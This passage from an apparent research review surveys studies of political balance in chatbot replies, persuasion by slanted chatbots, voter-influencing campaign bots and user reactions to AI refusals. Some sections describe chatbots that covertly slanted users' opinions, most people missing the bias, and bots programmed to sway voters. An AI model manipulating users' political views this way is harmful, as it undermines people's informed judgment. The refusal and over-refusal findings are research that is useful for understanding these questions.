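These scores are average ratings, not the share of people who approved. "Neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so the balanced reply received mild approval on average. Each side rated it only slightly lower than an argument for its own position. It scored 0.08 higher than GPT's default among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals.

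Grok's default looks even-handed on average because liberals liked it more than conservatives did on some issues, such as abortion, and less on others, such as deportation. Both groups preferred the balanced reply.

Balanced replies lost more approval on some issues. Conservatives' approval on abortion was 26 percent lower for the balanced reply than for the conservative argument, and liberals' approval on cutting police funding was 14 percent lower than for the liberal argument. Some readers objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Still, only 4 percent of ratings for balanced replies expressed strong dislike, compared with 14 percent for one-sided arguments.

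The preference for balance may not extend to long conversations. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which people trusted and preferred chatbots that validated their opinions. People may want fairness when judging an anonymous essay but prefer agreement when talking about their own lives.

### What readers can miss

It is hard for people rating a reply to notice a missing argument on an unfamiliar subject, and someone who reads only one reply can't tell whether the model would have helped the other side equally well. Claude Sonnet 5's two replies about asking friends how much rent they pay each read as an even-handed test of the user's view, but both favoured asking.

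Even a deliberate slant can go unnoticed. In Fisher, Feng and colleagues' experiment, 54 percent of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised the bias. The slanted and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques and differed mainly in emphasis. When discussing a city budget, for example, the conservative chatbot stressed safety and veterans' sacrifices and the liberal one stressed equality and care for vulnerable residents, either of which could pass for ordinary advice.

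A factually accurate text can also be slanted. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests over ethnic studies in 1968. People who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave slightly more liberal opinions on related issues than people who read Wikipedia's, by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The researchers found no significant difference when they looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. Yale University described this experiment in *AI's hidden bias*. Because Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral, the 0.1-point difference does not measure how far GPT-4o is from neutrality.

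### Whether neutral replies move opinions

In Fisher, Feng and colleagues' experiment, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats discussed obscure topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The neutral version refused to take a stance on 76 percent of Political Compass propositions. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion were roughly four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one, for participants from both parties.

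The liberal chatbot had no detectable extra effect on those topics, because the neutral one had already moved both parties in the liberal direction. The neutral chatbot's replies may have had a liberal lean that the compass test missed, or people may have liked the policies once they understood them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group that learnt about the topics without a chatbot. The conservative chatbot also had no significant effect on Republicans' views of topics that conservatives usually support, perhaps because Republicans already supported them.

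*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three kinds of chatbot among 83 people. After the discussion, 31 percent of those with a balanced chatbot had changed their opinion, compared with 33 percent of those whose chatbot agreed with them and 59 percent of those whose chatbot opposed them. Only the difference between the balanced and opposing chatbots was statistically significant, and it would fall just short with the usual correction for small samples. Some people in the balanced group might have changed their answers without any chatbot.

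A larger experiment suggests why influencing voters isn't always a fault. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan source. The study had 2,474 voters in California and Texas, and those who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source, they were more likely to intend to vote and less hostile to the other party, and their choice of candidates matched their policy views more closely. The guide therefore had political effects without being told to favour anyone, unlike campaign chatbots. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that chatbots programmed to support a candidate influenced voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, apparently most of all those who had opposed the candidate.

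A chatbot can also lose people's trust while having an effect they might welcome. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots identified with one party but took positions that people didn't expect from it. These conversations may reduce polarisation, but they lowered trust in AI. A developer that trained a model only for trust could therefore train it out of giving replies that help people understand their opponents.

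### How people react to refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system. Some people saw no refusals, some saw a few and some saw many, with or without a reason. The other replies were a mix of correct and false answers. People were most satisfied with the correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

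Giving a reason made occasional refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent. Refusing some questions also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate, so people apparently did not take a refusal as a sign of care.

The study left out political questions, and its refusals cited missing or conflicting information. People might be more forgiving of a model that declines to say how they should vote, but Nahar and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, citing an earlier study that found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds. If the people who rate replies for developers also dislike refusals, training on their ratings would reduce refusals and favour replies that engage with the question. On a contested question, such a reply could present both sides or give an opinion the rater shares.
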